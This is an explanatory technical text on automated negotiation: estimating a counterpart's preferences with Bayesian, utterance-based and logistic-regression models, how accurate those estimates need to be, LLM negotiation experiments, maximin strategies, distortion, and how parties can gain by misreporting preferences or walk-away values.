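To judge whether a profile makes an offer likely, A has to know how much utility B was aiming for when it made the offer. A can't observe this, so Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that B begins with its favourite contract and concedes steadily. In round t, B's target is u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t. The likelihood of an offer o under profile h then follows a bell curve:

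P(o | h) ∝ exp( −(U_h(o) − u′(t))² / 2σ² )

Here U_h(o) is what the offer would be worth to B if h were its true profile. The closer this value is to the target, the higher the likelihood. The spread σ expresses how unsure A is about B's tactics, and a smaller σ makes the model learn faster.

Take two issues and two candidate profiles. A "delivery-first" supplier puts 2/3 of the weight on delivery and 1/3 on price, and a "price-first" supplier does the reverse. In round 4, B proposes its ideal delivery time (score 1) at a mediocre price (score 0.4). The offer would be worth 0.8 to a delivery-first supplier and 0.6 to a price-first one. The target for round 4 is 0.8. With σ at 0.135, the offer is three times as likely to come from the delivery-first supplier. Only the ratio matters, so write the likelihoods as 0.6 and 0.2. If A began with a probability of 0.5 for each profile, the new probability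 of delivery-first is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

A estimates the contract's value to B as the weighted average over both profiles, 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Averaging also makes up for the crude list of shapes, because a mixture of simple shapes can come close to a complicated one.

The Bayesian model extracts more information from each offer than counting does, because it uses the whole contract and the time at which B proposed it. But using the time can also produce errors. If B is stubborn and repeats the same offer in round 10, and A has learned nothing in between, the target will have fallen to 0.5, which is closer to the price-first figure of 0.6 than to the delivery-first figure of 0.8. The bell curve now makes the offer nine times as likely under price-first as under delivery-first, so the probability of delivery-first drops from 0.75 to 0.25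 solely because the round number has changed.

For the same reason, a tough bidder looks like one with extreme preferences. Suppose that by round 10 B has shortened its delivery time by one day and conceded nothing else. Under a model in which B has given up half its utility by then, the offer makes sense only if that day matters a great deal to B. An agent with a social aim might then work hard to spare B a faster delivery that B would hardly mind.

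Hindriks and Tykhonov grant that steady concession may be an unrealistic assumption. They defend it by arguing that parties usually have to concede something to reach a deal, and that other researchers commonly assume the same. They think it is feasible to learn an opponent's strategy only from several negotiations in a row. If an agent has such a history, as ChargingBoul does, its designer could give the model a later and steeper concession curve for an opponent known to hold out.

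Language models' preferences may be harder to estimate, because their bargaining may not follow those preferences closely. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate car purchases over ten contract terms, each with randomly drawn utilities. The final agreements depended much more on the first price offered than on these utilities. If the offers made along the way follow the same pattern, they are weak evidence about what an agent's principal wants, and a better rule for updating estimates from them would not help much.

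### Adding what the other side says

Many negotiators make remarks as well as offers. B might say that it has some room on price but that its lorries are busy until the end of the month. A model that uses only offers leaves out the information in such remarks.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extends Hindriks and Tykhonov's method to include such remarks. A language model reduces each utterance to a target and a stance. The target is an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options, and the stance is something like "prefer" or "oppose". The rest of the method uses ordinary probability, without the language model.

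The conversion uses a rule called Luce's choice axiom. If B speaks up for an issue, the probability that it picks a particular one equals that issue's share of the total weight. A delivery-first supplier would therefore name delivery with probability 2/3, and a price-first one with probability 1/3. The update multiplies everything together:

P(h | offer, remark) ∝ P(offer | h) × P(remark | h) × P(h)

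Suppose the round-4 offer came with a remark that delivery matters to B. The offer alone had brought the probability that B puts delivery first to 0.75, leaving 0.25 for the alternative. To account for the remark, the agent multiplies these probabilities by 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.5 and 0.083. Rescaling them to sum to 1 brings the probability that B puts delivery first to 0.86.

The formula treats the offer and the remark as separate pieces of evidence. But the remark often just explains the offer it accompanies, so the model counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. It also assumes B's remarks are broadly truthful. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving less weight to remarks that conflict with a party's offers, but leave this for later work.

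The test was a simulated negotiation among six parties about building a sports facility, with five issues, 24 rounds and two parties holding a veto. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 were acceptable to at least five parties including both veto holders, and only 3 to all six. GPT-4.1 played every party, with 500 runs for each method. In the table, every party uses the method listed. The error is the mean squared error of the leading party's estimates of the others' scores.

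| Method | Error | All six agree | At least five agree, with both veto holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and remarks, Bayesian | 159 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Offers only, Bayesian | 189 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 163 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| No explicit estimate | – | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The gain in accuracy is modest. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 12.6, 13.7 and 12.8 points. The combined method was the most accurate for only two of the five opponents. Estimates from offers alone were more accurate for the mayor (a squared error of 112 against 159), and the language model's direct guesses were more accurate for the environmental group (129 against 201).

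The agreement rates are more surprising. The direct guesses were nearly as accurate on average as the combined method, but all six parties agreed only half as often as with that method, and less often than with no explicit estimate. Konishi and colleagues think it probably helped that the combined method's accuracy was more balanced across the parties, since a deal for six can fail if the proposer misjudges one of them. But balance can't be the whole explanation, because the offers-only model was the most uneven of the three, with errors from 112 to 324, and all six parties still agreed in 56% of its runs. Perhaps the Bayesian estimates are steadier from round to round, but the experiment did not measure this.

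The remarks also helped only when every party used them. When only the leading party built counterpart models, the rates of full agreement were 0.46 with remarks and 0.45 without, a difference well within the noise. For agreement among at least five parties, the offers-only model did slightly better in both arrangements.

The method does not estimate walk-away values, so an agent that wants the largest Nash product would still lack one of the two things it needs. Konishi and colleagues also leave estimating these values for later. Hindriks and Tykhonov mention earlier work that used Bayes' rule to learn an opponent's walk-away value, but only for negotiations over a single issue.

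### Learning from acceptances and rejections

B's answers to other parties' offers are evidence too. Stern and colleagues' agent, HerbT+, treats every offer an opponent makes or accepts as a "yes" and every offer the opponent rejects as a "no". When B rejects an offer and makes a counter-offer, HerbT+ records a "no" for the first and a "yes" for the second.

HerbT+ uses these examples to estimate the probability that B would accept any given contract. It does this with logistic regression, which assigns a number to each possible value of each issue. The numbers for the values in the contract and a constant add up to a total, z, which is converted into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose the constant is −1, delivery in 30 days adds 2, delivery in 10 days adds nothing, and a high price adds 1. A contract with 30-day delivery and a high price has z = 2 and a probability of 0.88. Changing delivery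 to 10 days lowers z to 0 and the probability to 0.5.

HerbT+ then uses this probability as a stand-in for B's utility, assuming that B is more likely to accept a contract the better it is for B. Additive utility suits the method because both the utility and z are sums over the issues.

Three details of the learning are unusual:

- HerbT+ fits the model again from scratch on every turn and goes through the examples in the order they arrived, so recent behaviour counts most.
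- Each fit starts from random negative numbers. Early on, therefore, the model predicts rejection for almost everything. HerbT+ opens with contracts that suit itself, and the opponents' responses are informative.
- The fresh starts produce a different model each turn. Most may be mediocre, but a single good offer is enough to close a deal. In one set of negotiations, social welfare was 0.751 with fresh starts and 0.712 with one continuously updated model.

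With β as the weight from 0 to 1 that the user puts on social welfare, HerbT+ scores each contract as

score = β × social part + (1 − β) × individual part

The social part is an average of HerbT+'s own utility and the squares of the opponents' acceptance probabilities. Squaring turns 0.9 into 0.81 but 0.5 into 0.25, so doubtful estimates have less influence. The individual part equals the opponents' average acceptance probability if HerbT+'s own utility exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. The threshold starts at 1 and falls towards the walk-away value during the negotiation. HerbT+ proposes the contract with the highest score, and it accepts an incoming offer that, after discounting, scores at least as high as the proposal it would make next. At β = 1 the threshold has no effect, so HerbT+ does not require a minimum utility for itself.

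Stern and colleagues tested HerbT+ in three-party negotiations of up to 180 rounds. The opponents were 63 agents from the 2015–2018 competitions, and 15 of the most successful served as rivals for comparison. There were seven domains, meaning sets of issues with their utilities, discount factor and walk-away values. With β at 1, the average utility per party, after discounting, came out as follows:

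| Domain | Possible deals | Discount factor | HerbT+ | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.2 | **0.354** | 0.271 |
| B | 320 | 0.5 | **0.277** | 0.251 |
| C | 320 | 0.8 | **0.751** | 0.746 |
| D | 25 | 1 (no discounting) | 0.744 | **0.763** |
| E | 65,536 | 0.5 | **0.655** | 0.640 |
| F | 49 | 0.5 | **0.595** | 0.538 |
| G | 25 | 0.8 | **0.596** | 0.592 |

HerbT+ came first in six of the seven domains, by a wide margin where discounting was heavy and a narrow one where it was light. Domain D was the only one without discounting, so Stern and colleagues reran A, B and C without it, and HerbT+ lost in all three. In B, it scored 0.329 and the best rival scored 0.398. Its six wins therefore depended partly on the choice of domains. At lower values of β, HerbT+ still beat most of the agents in most domains, but when β was close to 0, the agent Atlas3, which had won both categories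 of the 2015 competition, usually did better.

HerbT+ appears to succeed mainly because it reaches agreement quickly. With β at 1 and a discount factor of 0.2, it turned down about one offer in 200 in domain A. To test whether the counterpart model mattered, Stern and colleagues built a version that accepted every offer. At the same discount factor, this version scored 0.345 against HerbT+'s 0.358 in domain A and was marginally ahead in domain B. So when delay sharply reduces the value of a deal, knowing what the others want adds almost nothing over accepting every offer. The model is more useful when delay matters less. With a discount factor of 0.8, HerbT+ scored 0.486 in domain A, compared with 0.436 for the version that accepted everything.

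In domain B, Stern and colleagues also compared the estimates directly with the opponents' true utilities. The correlation was above 0.5, and logistic regression had a smaller average error than the three other learning methods they tried. A correlation of exactly 0.5 would account for only a quarter of the variation in the true utilities, which may be enough for some uses of the estimate but not for others.

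The choice of negotiating partners made a larger difference to HerbT+'s result. In domain A, it was 0.354 among all 63 agents, 0.483 among agents that had done well in the competition's social-welfare category, and 0.730 in negotiations between three copies of HerbT+. Copies share a strategy as well as an aim, so 0.730 is an upper limit on the result that shared commitment might produce in that domain. Several agents that were strong in the competition never reached a deal with their own copies there.

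#### What an acceptance leaves out

B's answers depend on the deadline and its strategy as well as its preferences. In the four-contract example, R is worth 60 to B and Q is worth 50. Suppose A proposes R early and B turns it down because it is holding out for S. In the last round A proposes Q, and B accepts because it would otherwise get nothing. HerbT+ would record a "no" for R and a "yes" for Q, the reverse of B's preference.

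An agent could correct for this if it knew B's deadline and B's rule for accepting offers. But agents often keep that rule secret to avoid exploitation, as Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) point out in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*. The problem is worst in domains without discounting. Opponents there have no reason to concede until late, so their early rejections reveal little. Stern and colleagues attribute HerbT+'s weaker results in those domains to this and to the fact that its speed no longer brings any advantage.

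Even an accurate acceptance probability doesn't measure how much a contract is worth to B. Close to the deadline, B might be almost certain to accept either R or S, so both would get a probability near 1, although S is worth a third more to B. The estimate works best around the boundary between contracts that B accepts and those it refuses, which helps A close a deal but not judge how much better off B would be with S.

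Another difficulty arises only when B is also socially minded. A fully social B would accept P, which is worth 30 to it, because P is worth 95 to A. If A takes the acceptance as a sign of B's own preference, it will conclude that P is good for B. Stern and colleagues note that their model can fit such an opponent, since a mixture of additive utilities is itself additive. However, the model then fits B's goal rather than B's own utility. Counting and Bayesian models have the same problem, because B's offers also reflect its concern for A.

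Two fully social agents can each end up demanding their own favourite contract if each mistakes the other's goal, the average of the two utilities, for the other's own utility. B adds its own utility to the average and gets 92.5 for P, 110 for Q, 117 for R and 135 for S. It therefore pushes for S, the contract with the smallest true sum. A does the same calculation and pushes for P, which gets 157.5, well above the other contracts. Each agent believes its choice maximizes the sum of the two utilities. HerbT+ did well against copies of itself, so the mistake does not always lead to poor results, at least among agents that quickly accept what the others propose.

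## How accurate the estimate must be, and what to do when it is not

A counterpart model can be wrong about all of B's utilities and still lead A to the right contract. A uses the estimates only to decide what to propose and accept, so an error matters only when it changes one of those decisions. The size of the error needed to change a decision depends on how close the best contracts are to each other.

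### How much error a choice can absorb

Suppose buyer A maximises the Nash product, knows its own utilities and correctly takes both walk-away values to be 0. With accurate figures for supplier B, it proposes Q (70 for A, 50 for B) rather than R (54 for A, 60 for B). It switches to R if its estimate of Q's value to B falls below 54/70, or 0.771, of its estimate of R's value to B. The true ratio is 50/60, or 0.833, so A only has to underrate Q relative to R by about 7% to switch. Estimates built from a few offers will often miss by that much. However, the mistake only lowers the Nash product from 3,500 to 3,240, and B gains 10 from it.

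| Contract A picks instead of Q | How far A must overrate it for B, relative to Q | Change for A | Change for B | Loss of Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 8% | −16 | +10 | 7% |
| P | 23% | +25 | −20 | 19% |
| S | 46% | −40 | +30 | 31% |

In general, as in the example, A loses a lot only when its estimates are far off. It prefers a worse contract only if its errors are large enough to offset the gap between the two true products. If A's estimate of the ratio between any two contracts' gains for B is never off by more than a factor of k, the contract it picks has at least 1/k of the largest product. If those estimates are within 10%, A therefore loses at most about 9% of the largest product.

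The Nash product can understate the damage to one party. Moving from Q to P reduces the product by 19% but B's utility by 40%, and A gains 25 points from its own mistake. A designer should worry more about errors that benefit A, since A has no reason of its own to notice them.

An agent that wants the largest sum has less room for error. The total is 125 for P and 120 for Q, so A switches to Q if it thinks Q is worth 26 points more to B than P is, when the true difference is 20. The total falls by only 4%, but B gains 20 points and A loses 25, so two contracts with nearly equal totals can still differ greatly for each side.

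This tolerance may explain an odd result in *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024), where language models estimated each other's valuations as they bargained. A Claude Opus model estimated valuations with relatively low precision (below 0.8) but got the best negotiation results of all the models tested. The paper discusses this in terms of indistinguishable valuations. In the running example, very different figures for B all lead to Q, so A loses nothing by failing to tell them apart.

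### Which errors matter

Errors about contracts that are far from being chosen are mostly harmless. A could believe that S is worth 110 to B instead of 80 and still choose Q, because 30 × 110 is only 3,300. But an error of 5 points on R is enough to change the choice. So a model's average error over all possible contracts, the usual measure of accuracy, is a poor guide to whether it ranks the top few correctly.

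Mistakes about issue weights affect more of the estimate, because each weight enters the utility of every contract. Suppose A cares equally about price and delivery and has decided to give way on one of them. B puts 2/3 of its weight on delivery and 1/3 on price, so giving way on delivery is worth twice as much to B, while A loses the same amount either way. A will choose delivery whether it estimates B's weight on it at 0.55 or 0.9. If A reverses the order, it will give way on price, and B will get 1/3 instead of 2/3 while A gains nothing.

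Walk-away values matter too, as the earlier case of a rival offer showed. If A wrongly believes that B has an offer worth just 17, that is enough to move A from Q to R. The opposite mistake can lose the deal. If B has an offer worth 55 and A assumes it has none, A proposes Q, which is worth 50 to B, and B refuses. In an early round, A loses some time but learns something from the refusal. In the last round, both sides gain nothing beyond their walk-away values, although R would have suited both.

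### What better knowledge has bought in experiments

If estimates need only be roughly right, even perfect knowledge should add little in many negotiations. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, tested this with software from the 2010–2012 competitions. They plugged different counterpart models into the same bidding strategies. At each turn the agent listed contracts that were about equally good for itself and offered the one that its model rated best for the opponent. One version had perfect knowledge of the opponent's utilities and another had no model. With a three-minute deadline, the averages over seven domains and eight opponents were:

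| Counterpart model | Agent's own utility | Distance from nearest Pareto-optimal deal | Distance from Nash deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.0007 | 0.2442 |
| Best estimate (counting) | 0.7260 | 0.0017 | 0.2471 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.0059 | 0.2721 |
| Weakest estimate (Bayesian) | 0.7077 | 0.0071 | 0.2594 |

On average, the agent gained 0.016 from perfect knowledge and simple counting captured most of that gain, while the weakest estimate left the agent worse off than having no model. The gain from perfect knowledge varied widely across domains. It was 0.041 in the domain with 188,160 possible deals, but about 0.001 in the smallest domains. It was also larger where the typical deal was far from Pareto-optimal, because an uninformed choice there was likely to miss possible gains.

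Knowing the opponent's preferences increased joint gain here because the agent used that knowledge only to choose the opponent's favourite among deals that were equally good for itself. How much utility the agent demanded depended on time, not on this knowledge, and even with perfect knowledge the deals stayed far from the Nash deal. A socially minded agent also has to decide how much to give up, and this experiment did not measure how much knowledge helps with that decision.

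#### When people can see the other side's gain

People may use the same information differently. In *Effect of Awareness of Other Side's Gain on Negotiation Outcome* (Güngör, Çakan and colleagues, 2021), 24 students at Özyeğin University in Istanbul planned a joint holiday, with 320 possible combinations of destination, length, budget and amusements. Each student negotiated twice, once seeing only their own utility for each offer and once seeing the other side's as well. The most successful students won coffee gift cards.

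The sum of utilities was higher with both figures visible in six of the twelve pairs (50%) and lower in four (33%), a difference that could easily be chance. Of the students, 33% did better when they could see the other's utility and 46% did better when they could not. The difference in average utility was not significant.

The students' behaviour changed more than their results. The share who made highly assertive offers rose from 79% to 96%, and threats rose from three to six. But students also gave more arguments that appealed to both sides' interests, and fewer of them were insensitive to the other's preferences (12.5% instead of 25%). Some reported more frustration at unfair offers, which they could recognise only when they saw both sides' utilities. Seeing these seems to have helped students look for joint gains but also given them more cause for conflict. The gift cards rewarded individual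 success, so a group told to look after each other might have behaved better.

#### When language models get a list of priorities

Cosentino and colleagues, whose car-purchase negotiations appeared earlier, varied who received information about the other side. The buyer, the seller, both or neither got a coarse list that ranked the other party's priorities as critical, important or flexible. Each condition had 100 negotiations, with Alibaba's Qwen3 model on both sides. Utilities run from 0 for no deal to 1 for a party's ideal contract.

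| Who was informed | Buyer | Seller | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044, although the seller's loss is less than two standard errors. A seller that exploited its knowledge should have gained. In their written reasoning, informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Sellers then moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for much in return. For example, the final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave up its preferred car model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

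The rise in the sum needs correcting before it can be read as a joint gain, because the averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. Counting each failure as 0 for both sides gives a sum of 0.95 with nobody informed, 0.87 with only the seller informed and 0.99 with both informed. Cosentino and colleagues also reran the conditions with nobody informed and with both informed, as baselines for another test. This time 5% of negotiations failed with nobody informed and 13% with both informed, and the corrected sum was higher without information (1.05 against 1.01). The informed agents' deals were closer to Pareto-optimal (a distance of 0.053 instead of 0.084), but it is not clear that the information improved negotiations overall once failures are counted.

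Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents failures rose from 13% to 20%. The models they used, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, and newer ones may trade better. Designers should check separately whether an agent can use the information it has. A program that computes each possible deal's Nash product from the estimate and proposes the deal with the highest one does not depend on a language model's bargaining skill at that step.

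The clearest joint gain came when an intermediary, rather than either party, held the information. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a randomised experiment with 344 people, pairs bargained over the sale of a fictional web domain. After they reached a first agreement, a language model interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted. The model found value that the pairs had missed. Requiring both to accept also limits the harm from a bad estimate, because either party can reject the replacement and keep the original deal.

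### Fallbacks for a poor estimate

An agent that doubts its model can keep exploring by making offers that B would answer differently depending on which estimate is right. Exploration takes time. In the running example, if A can sign R now or find out for certain that Q is better, waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces each party's utility by less than about 4%, because the two products differ by 7%. If A would otherwise sign P, even a delay that reduces each party's utility by nearly 10% is worthwhile.

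Computing time also matters. In the tests by Baarslag and colleagues, one counting model was so slow that negotiations under the three-minute deadline averaged 4,745 rounds, compared with 7,352 without a model. The agent gained little more utility with this model than with none. When the researchers stopped the clock during each turn, the same model was the best of all the estimates.

Another fallback is for A to offer several deals that it values equally and let B choose. If A is indifferent between paying a little more and waiting a little longer, it can propose one version and then the other, or both at once where the procedure allows it. A gives up nothing, and the choice benefits B even if B is entirely selfish. Where A can make only one offer and has many to choose from, Baarslag and colleagues mention picking from the n contracts that the model rates highest instead of always using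 the top one. Neither method helps A decide how much to concede, because the deals are all worth the same to A.

A can also stay near the best offer that B has made so far. B has shown that it would sign that contract, so A does not have to guess. With additive utility and scores between 0 and 1, changing some of its terms lowers B's utility by at most the combined weight of the issues changed:

U_B(new) ≥ U_B(B's offer) − Σ wᵢ, summed over the changed issues

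If A is fairly sure that the payment date carries at most a tenth of B's weight, it can move that date and expect B to lose no more than 0.1, even without knowing which dates B prefers. The method works badly against a supplier that demands only S, because contracts close to S are worth little to A.

A neutral recommender can aim to give each party at least a minimum result. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) describes a generative model steered towards outcomes in which each side gets roughly a proportional share of what it values. Its recommendations fell short of that minimum by at most 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and welfare was at most 3% lower than under the Nash deal. However, each recommendation is a pair of utilities, and the nearest real contract may be worse for one or both sides. The system also relies on what each side declares about its values,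 so the minimum protects against lopsided deals only as far as those declarations are accurate.

### A guaranteed minimum with no estimate at all

An agent can do without a model of its counterpart under some negotiation rules. *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of alternating offers in which nobody may make the same offer twice. Both parties know the full list of possible contracts, rank them strictly, and prefer any contract to no deal. If they reject everything else, they sign the last contract left.

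With m contracts on the list, each party can reject about half of them before the list runs out. If m is odd, each can reject (m − 1)/2. If m is even, the party that makes the first offer can reject m/2 − 1 and the other can reject m/2. A party can therefore rule out that many contracts from the bottom of its ranking. The strategy is to offer only contracts ranked above these, accept any such offer and reject all others, recounting after each rejection. This is a maximin strategy, meaning it secures the best result a party can guarantee itself even if the other side is trying to do as much harm as possible.

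Take the four contracts, with A making the first offer. A can rule out S, and B can rule out P and Q, which leaves R:

1. A offers P, and B rejects it.
2. B offers S, and A rejects it.
3. A offers Q, and B rejects it, so they sign R.

If B goes first, B can rule out only P while A rules out R and S, and they sign Q. In both cases they sign one of the two middle contracts, without either learning anything about the other's ranking beforehand. Hazon and colleagues prove that whenever the two sets of ruled-out contracts don't overlap, as here, the parties reach the same result as two rational parties who know each other's full rankings.

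The guarantee has limits. If seven contracts are available and both parties rank them identically, A may offer its fourth choice and B will accept it, although both would have preferred the first. Hazon and colleagues suggest offering the best remaining contract each time, which avoids this. They also prove that no pair of strategies is best for both parties for every possible set of rankings. The guarantee also depends on the rules of the negotiation. Under ordinary alternating offers, B can repeat S until the deadline, and A's right to reject it only lets A avoid S.

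Hazon and colleagues ran a study with 150 people, but they tested only negotiations in which both sides could see both rankings and left negotiations without this information for future work. Participants chose a venue for a company retreat from seven cities, in ten cases with different degrees of disagreement. One hundred negotiated in pairs, and 50 negotiated with an agent that followed the strategy for full information.

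Among the human pairs, the outcome predicted by theory was the most common in eight of the ten cases, even though fewer than 20% of their offers followed the theoretical strategy. In one case the two sides' rankings were exactly opposite, so the maximin strategy would have led to the same city, London, without either side knowing the other's ranking. London was chosen by 23 of the 50 human pairs and 41 of the 49 pairs of a person and the agent. This gives the maximin strategy some support, but people who can't see the other side's ranking may well behave differently.

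In the same study, the agent also used its knowledge to exploit the other side. In one case the predicted outcome was Buenos Aires, the person's first choice, and about a quarter of the people proposed it early. The agent rejected it, and since nobody could offer it again, the agent could steer the negotiation to London, its own favourite. London was the result in 29 of 47 negotiations. In seven of the ten cases, the agent did significantly better than people in the same role, by 0.3 to 1.1 places in its ranking.

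### What rankings alone can cost

A contract in the top half of a ranking may still be worth very little. Suppose there are only two contracts. A values them at 51 and 49, and B values them at 0 and 100. The rankings are opposed, so they give no reason to prefer the second contract, but the contracts' total values are 51 and 149. Choosing the first loses almost two thirds of the possible total.

Researchers call the worst such loss distortion. According to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) defines it for a rule that sees only rankings as

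distortion = the largest value, over all possible utilities, of (largest possible sum) / (sum under the option the rule picks)

A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule never loses anything. In the two-contract example, the ratio is 149/51, or about 2.9, and it approaches 3 as A gets closer to indifference.

The general results concern elections with many voters. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) reports that with m options, no rule that picks a winner without randomness can keep distortion below the order of m². A suitable lottery reduces this to the order of √m. If the utilities are costs that behave like distances, so that people dislike an option more the farther it is from them, the lowest possible distortion is 3, however many options there are. Knowing something about how people's preferences are structured can therefore make up for much of the missing detail.

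The worst case is milder with two parties. If each party's utilities are scaled to add up to 1 over the m contracts, A's favourite is worth at least 1/m to A. No other contract is worth more to A, and none is worth more than 1 to B. The largest possible sum of utilities is therefore at most m + 1 times the sum from signing A's favourite, or 5 times for four contracts.

Real losses are usually much smaller than the worst case. In the running example, a rule that uses only the rankings and treats the parties alike would choose Q or R, which have 96% and 91% of the largest sum. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) objects to judging rules by their worst profile, however rare, and argues that worst-case figures may fail to explain why some rules work well in practice. For a designer, the worst case is more useful as a warning about situations in which one party hardly cares and the other cares a great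 deal.

An agent can ask for more than a bare ranking but less than a full set of utilities. *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information* (2021) studies the division of goods when each party reports only its k favourites in order, and the designer can choose k to balance effort against lost welfare. The paper also cites work on how much distortion falls as people supply more information. In the two-contract example, A would need to ask B only one more question, about how much worse the first contract would be for B than the second.

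## Asking for preferences, and how false answers change the outcome

An agent can avoid much of this guesswork by asking. Buyer A learns more from one true answer about which term matters most to supplier B than from several rounds of offers. Asking can also reveal that the two sides already want the same thing. Suppose both companies want delivery at the end of the month, but each assumes the other wants it at the start. Both may propose the 15th as a compromise, and neither would discover the mistake from those offers. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to get it in one agreement out of five.

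Many people still withhold their preferences because they fear being exploited. When they do answer, they may lie, and they have more reason to lie to an agent that takes their interests into account.

### Why a considerate listener attracts lies

Suppose A maximises its own points plus α times B's points. A's concern weight, α, runs from 0, for a selfish agent, to 1, for an agent that wants the largest total. A believes any figures between 0 and 100 that B reports.

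If B is honest, A chooses P whatever α is, and B gets 30. To get S instead, B can report 100 for S and 0 for the other three contracts. S then scores 30 + 100α against 95 for P, so the lie works once α is above 0.65. At lower values of α, B can use the same trick to get a contract that costs A less:

| A's concern weight α | Best contract B can get by lying | Worth to B | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
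| Below 0.25 | P | 30 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.41 | Q | 50 | 20 |
| 0.41 to 0.65 | R | 60 | 30 |
| Above 0.65 | S | 80 | 50 |

The more A adjusts to what B says it needs, the more B gains by overstating it.

B gains by exaggerating what is at stake if A wants the largest sum, but by understating it if A looks after whoever is worse off. If B reports only a third of its true figures, it appears to be the worse-off party under every contract, and the contract with the largest minimum changes from R to S. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes a similar lie for parties who divide a set of goods under an egalitarian rule. Each party gains by understating the value of the goods it is about to receive and exaggerating the value of the ones it gives up.

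### A false walk-away value

If A maximises the Nash product, B gains nothing by multiplying all its figures by the same number, but it can gain by lying about its walk-away value. Suppose B falsely claims that another customer has offered it a contract worth 40. A then moves from Q to S, just as it would if the offer were real.

| | B is honest, A proposes Q | B claims 40, A proposes S |
|---|---|---|
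| Worth to A | 70 | 30 |
| Worth to B | 50 | 80 |
| Sum | 120 | 110 |
| True Nash product | 3,500 | 2,400 |

B gains 30 points and A loses 40. By the true figures, A has picked the contract with the lowest Nash product and the lowest sum of the four.

B does not have to choose the lie precisely, since any claim between 35 and 80 leads to S. More generally, *Bargaining-based Mobile Data Offloading* (2014), which applies Nash's theory to mobile networks, notes that a party with a higher walk-away value can obtain more under the Nash solution. Asking for less detail does not necessarily prevent manipulation. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that parties can still manipulate Nash bargaining when every item is worth either 1 or 0 to them.

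A can also make a false claim. If both sides claim 40, maximizing the Nash product gives Q again, the same result as when both tell the truth. But B could then get R by raising its claim to 45, and A could get Q back by raising its own to 47. Once A claims more than 54 and B more than 50, no contract satisfies both claims, so they reach no agreement, even though all four contracts would have been acceptable to both.

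### Goals that look cheaper than they are

B can also reduce its apparent gain by understating how much the deal itself is worth to it. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) illustrates this with two robots that have to rearrange blocks on a table. Picking up or putting down a block takes one unit of work. Either robot would need 8 units to reach its goal alone, and reaching it is worth 8 to that robot.

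Together, they can reach both goals with 8 units of work, but one robot has to do 6 and the other only 2. They toss a coin for the roles, so each expects to do 4 units and gain 4.

The first robot wants the black block on top of a grey one, but suppose it says that any block underneath will do. It could reach this easier goal alone with 2 units of work, so it appears unwilling to do more than 2, and the second robot has to do the other 6. The liar gains 6 and the second robot gains 2. The liar still gets the black block onto a grey one, because the only arrangement that satisfies both the second robot's goal and the liar's stated goal also satisfies the liar's true goal.

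The first robot can get the same result with a lie that looks fairer, by declaring a quite different goal that it could reach alone for 4 units. Judged by the declared goals, each robot gains 2 from the joint plan, but the liar actually gains 6. The true total gain is 8 in every case, so a designer who measured only total welfare would not notice the lie.

The total does fall when everyone understates what their goals are worth. Each robot would like the other to do more of the work, which creates a free-rider problem. If both understate, the declared values may no longer cover the cost of the joint plan, and the robots reach no agreement.

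### Claiming to be bolder

Because the Nash product favours the less risk-averse party, B also has a reason to understate its risk aversion. B would actually give up R only for at least a 75% chance of S. Suppose it claims that a 56% chance would be enough and exaggerates in the same way about P and Q. Its reported figures for P, Q, R and S are then 11, 31, 45 and 80 instead of 30, 50, 60 and 80. This makes R the option with the largest Nash product, instead of Q, and B gains 10 points.

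Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this lie for two parties dividing a single good, such as a sum of money. Everyone knows that both want more of it, so they can lie only about their attitude to risk. If the rules allow any claim from very cautious to neutral, claiming to be neutral is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other party says. Both therefore claim to be neutral and split the good equally.

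A cautious party can gain by pretending to be risk-neutral, as a simplified example from Gómez (2003), *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, shows. A share t of the good is worth √t to the cautious party, and the rest is worth 1 − t to a risk-neutral one. The product √t × (1 − t) is largest at t = 1/3, so the cautious party gets a third if it is honest and half if it pretends to be risk-neutral. The risk-neutral party is already telling the truth and has no bolder claim available. The lie arguably makes the division fairer, because it cancels a penalty for caution that is hard to justify.

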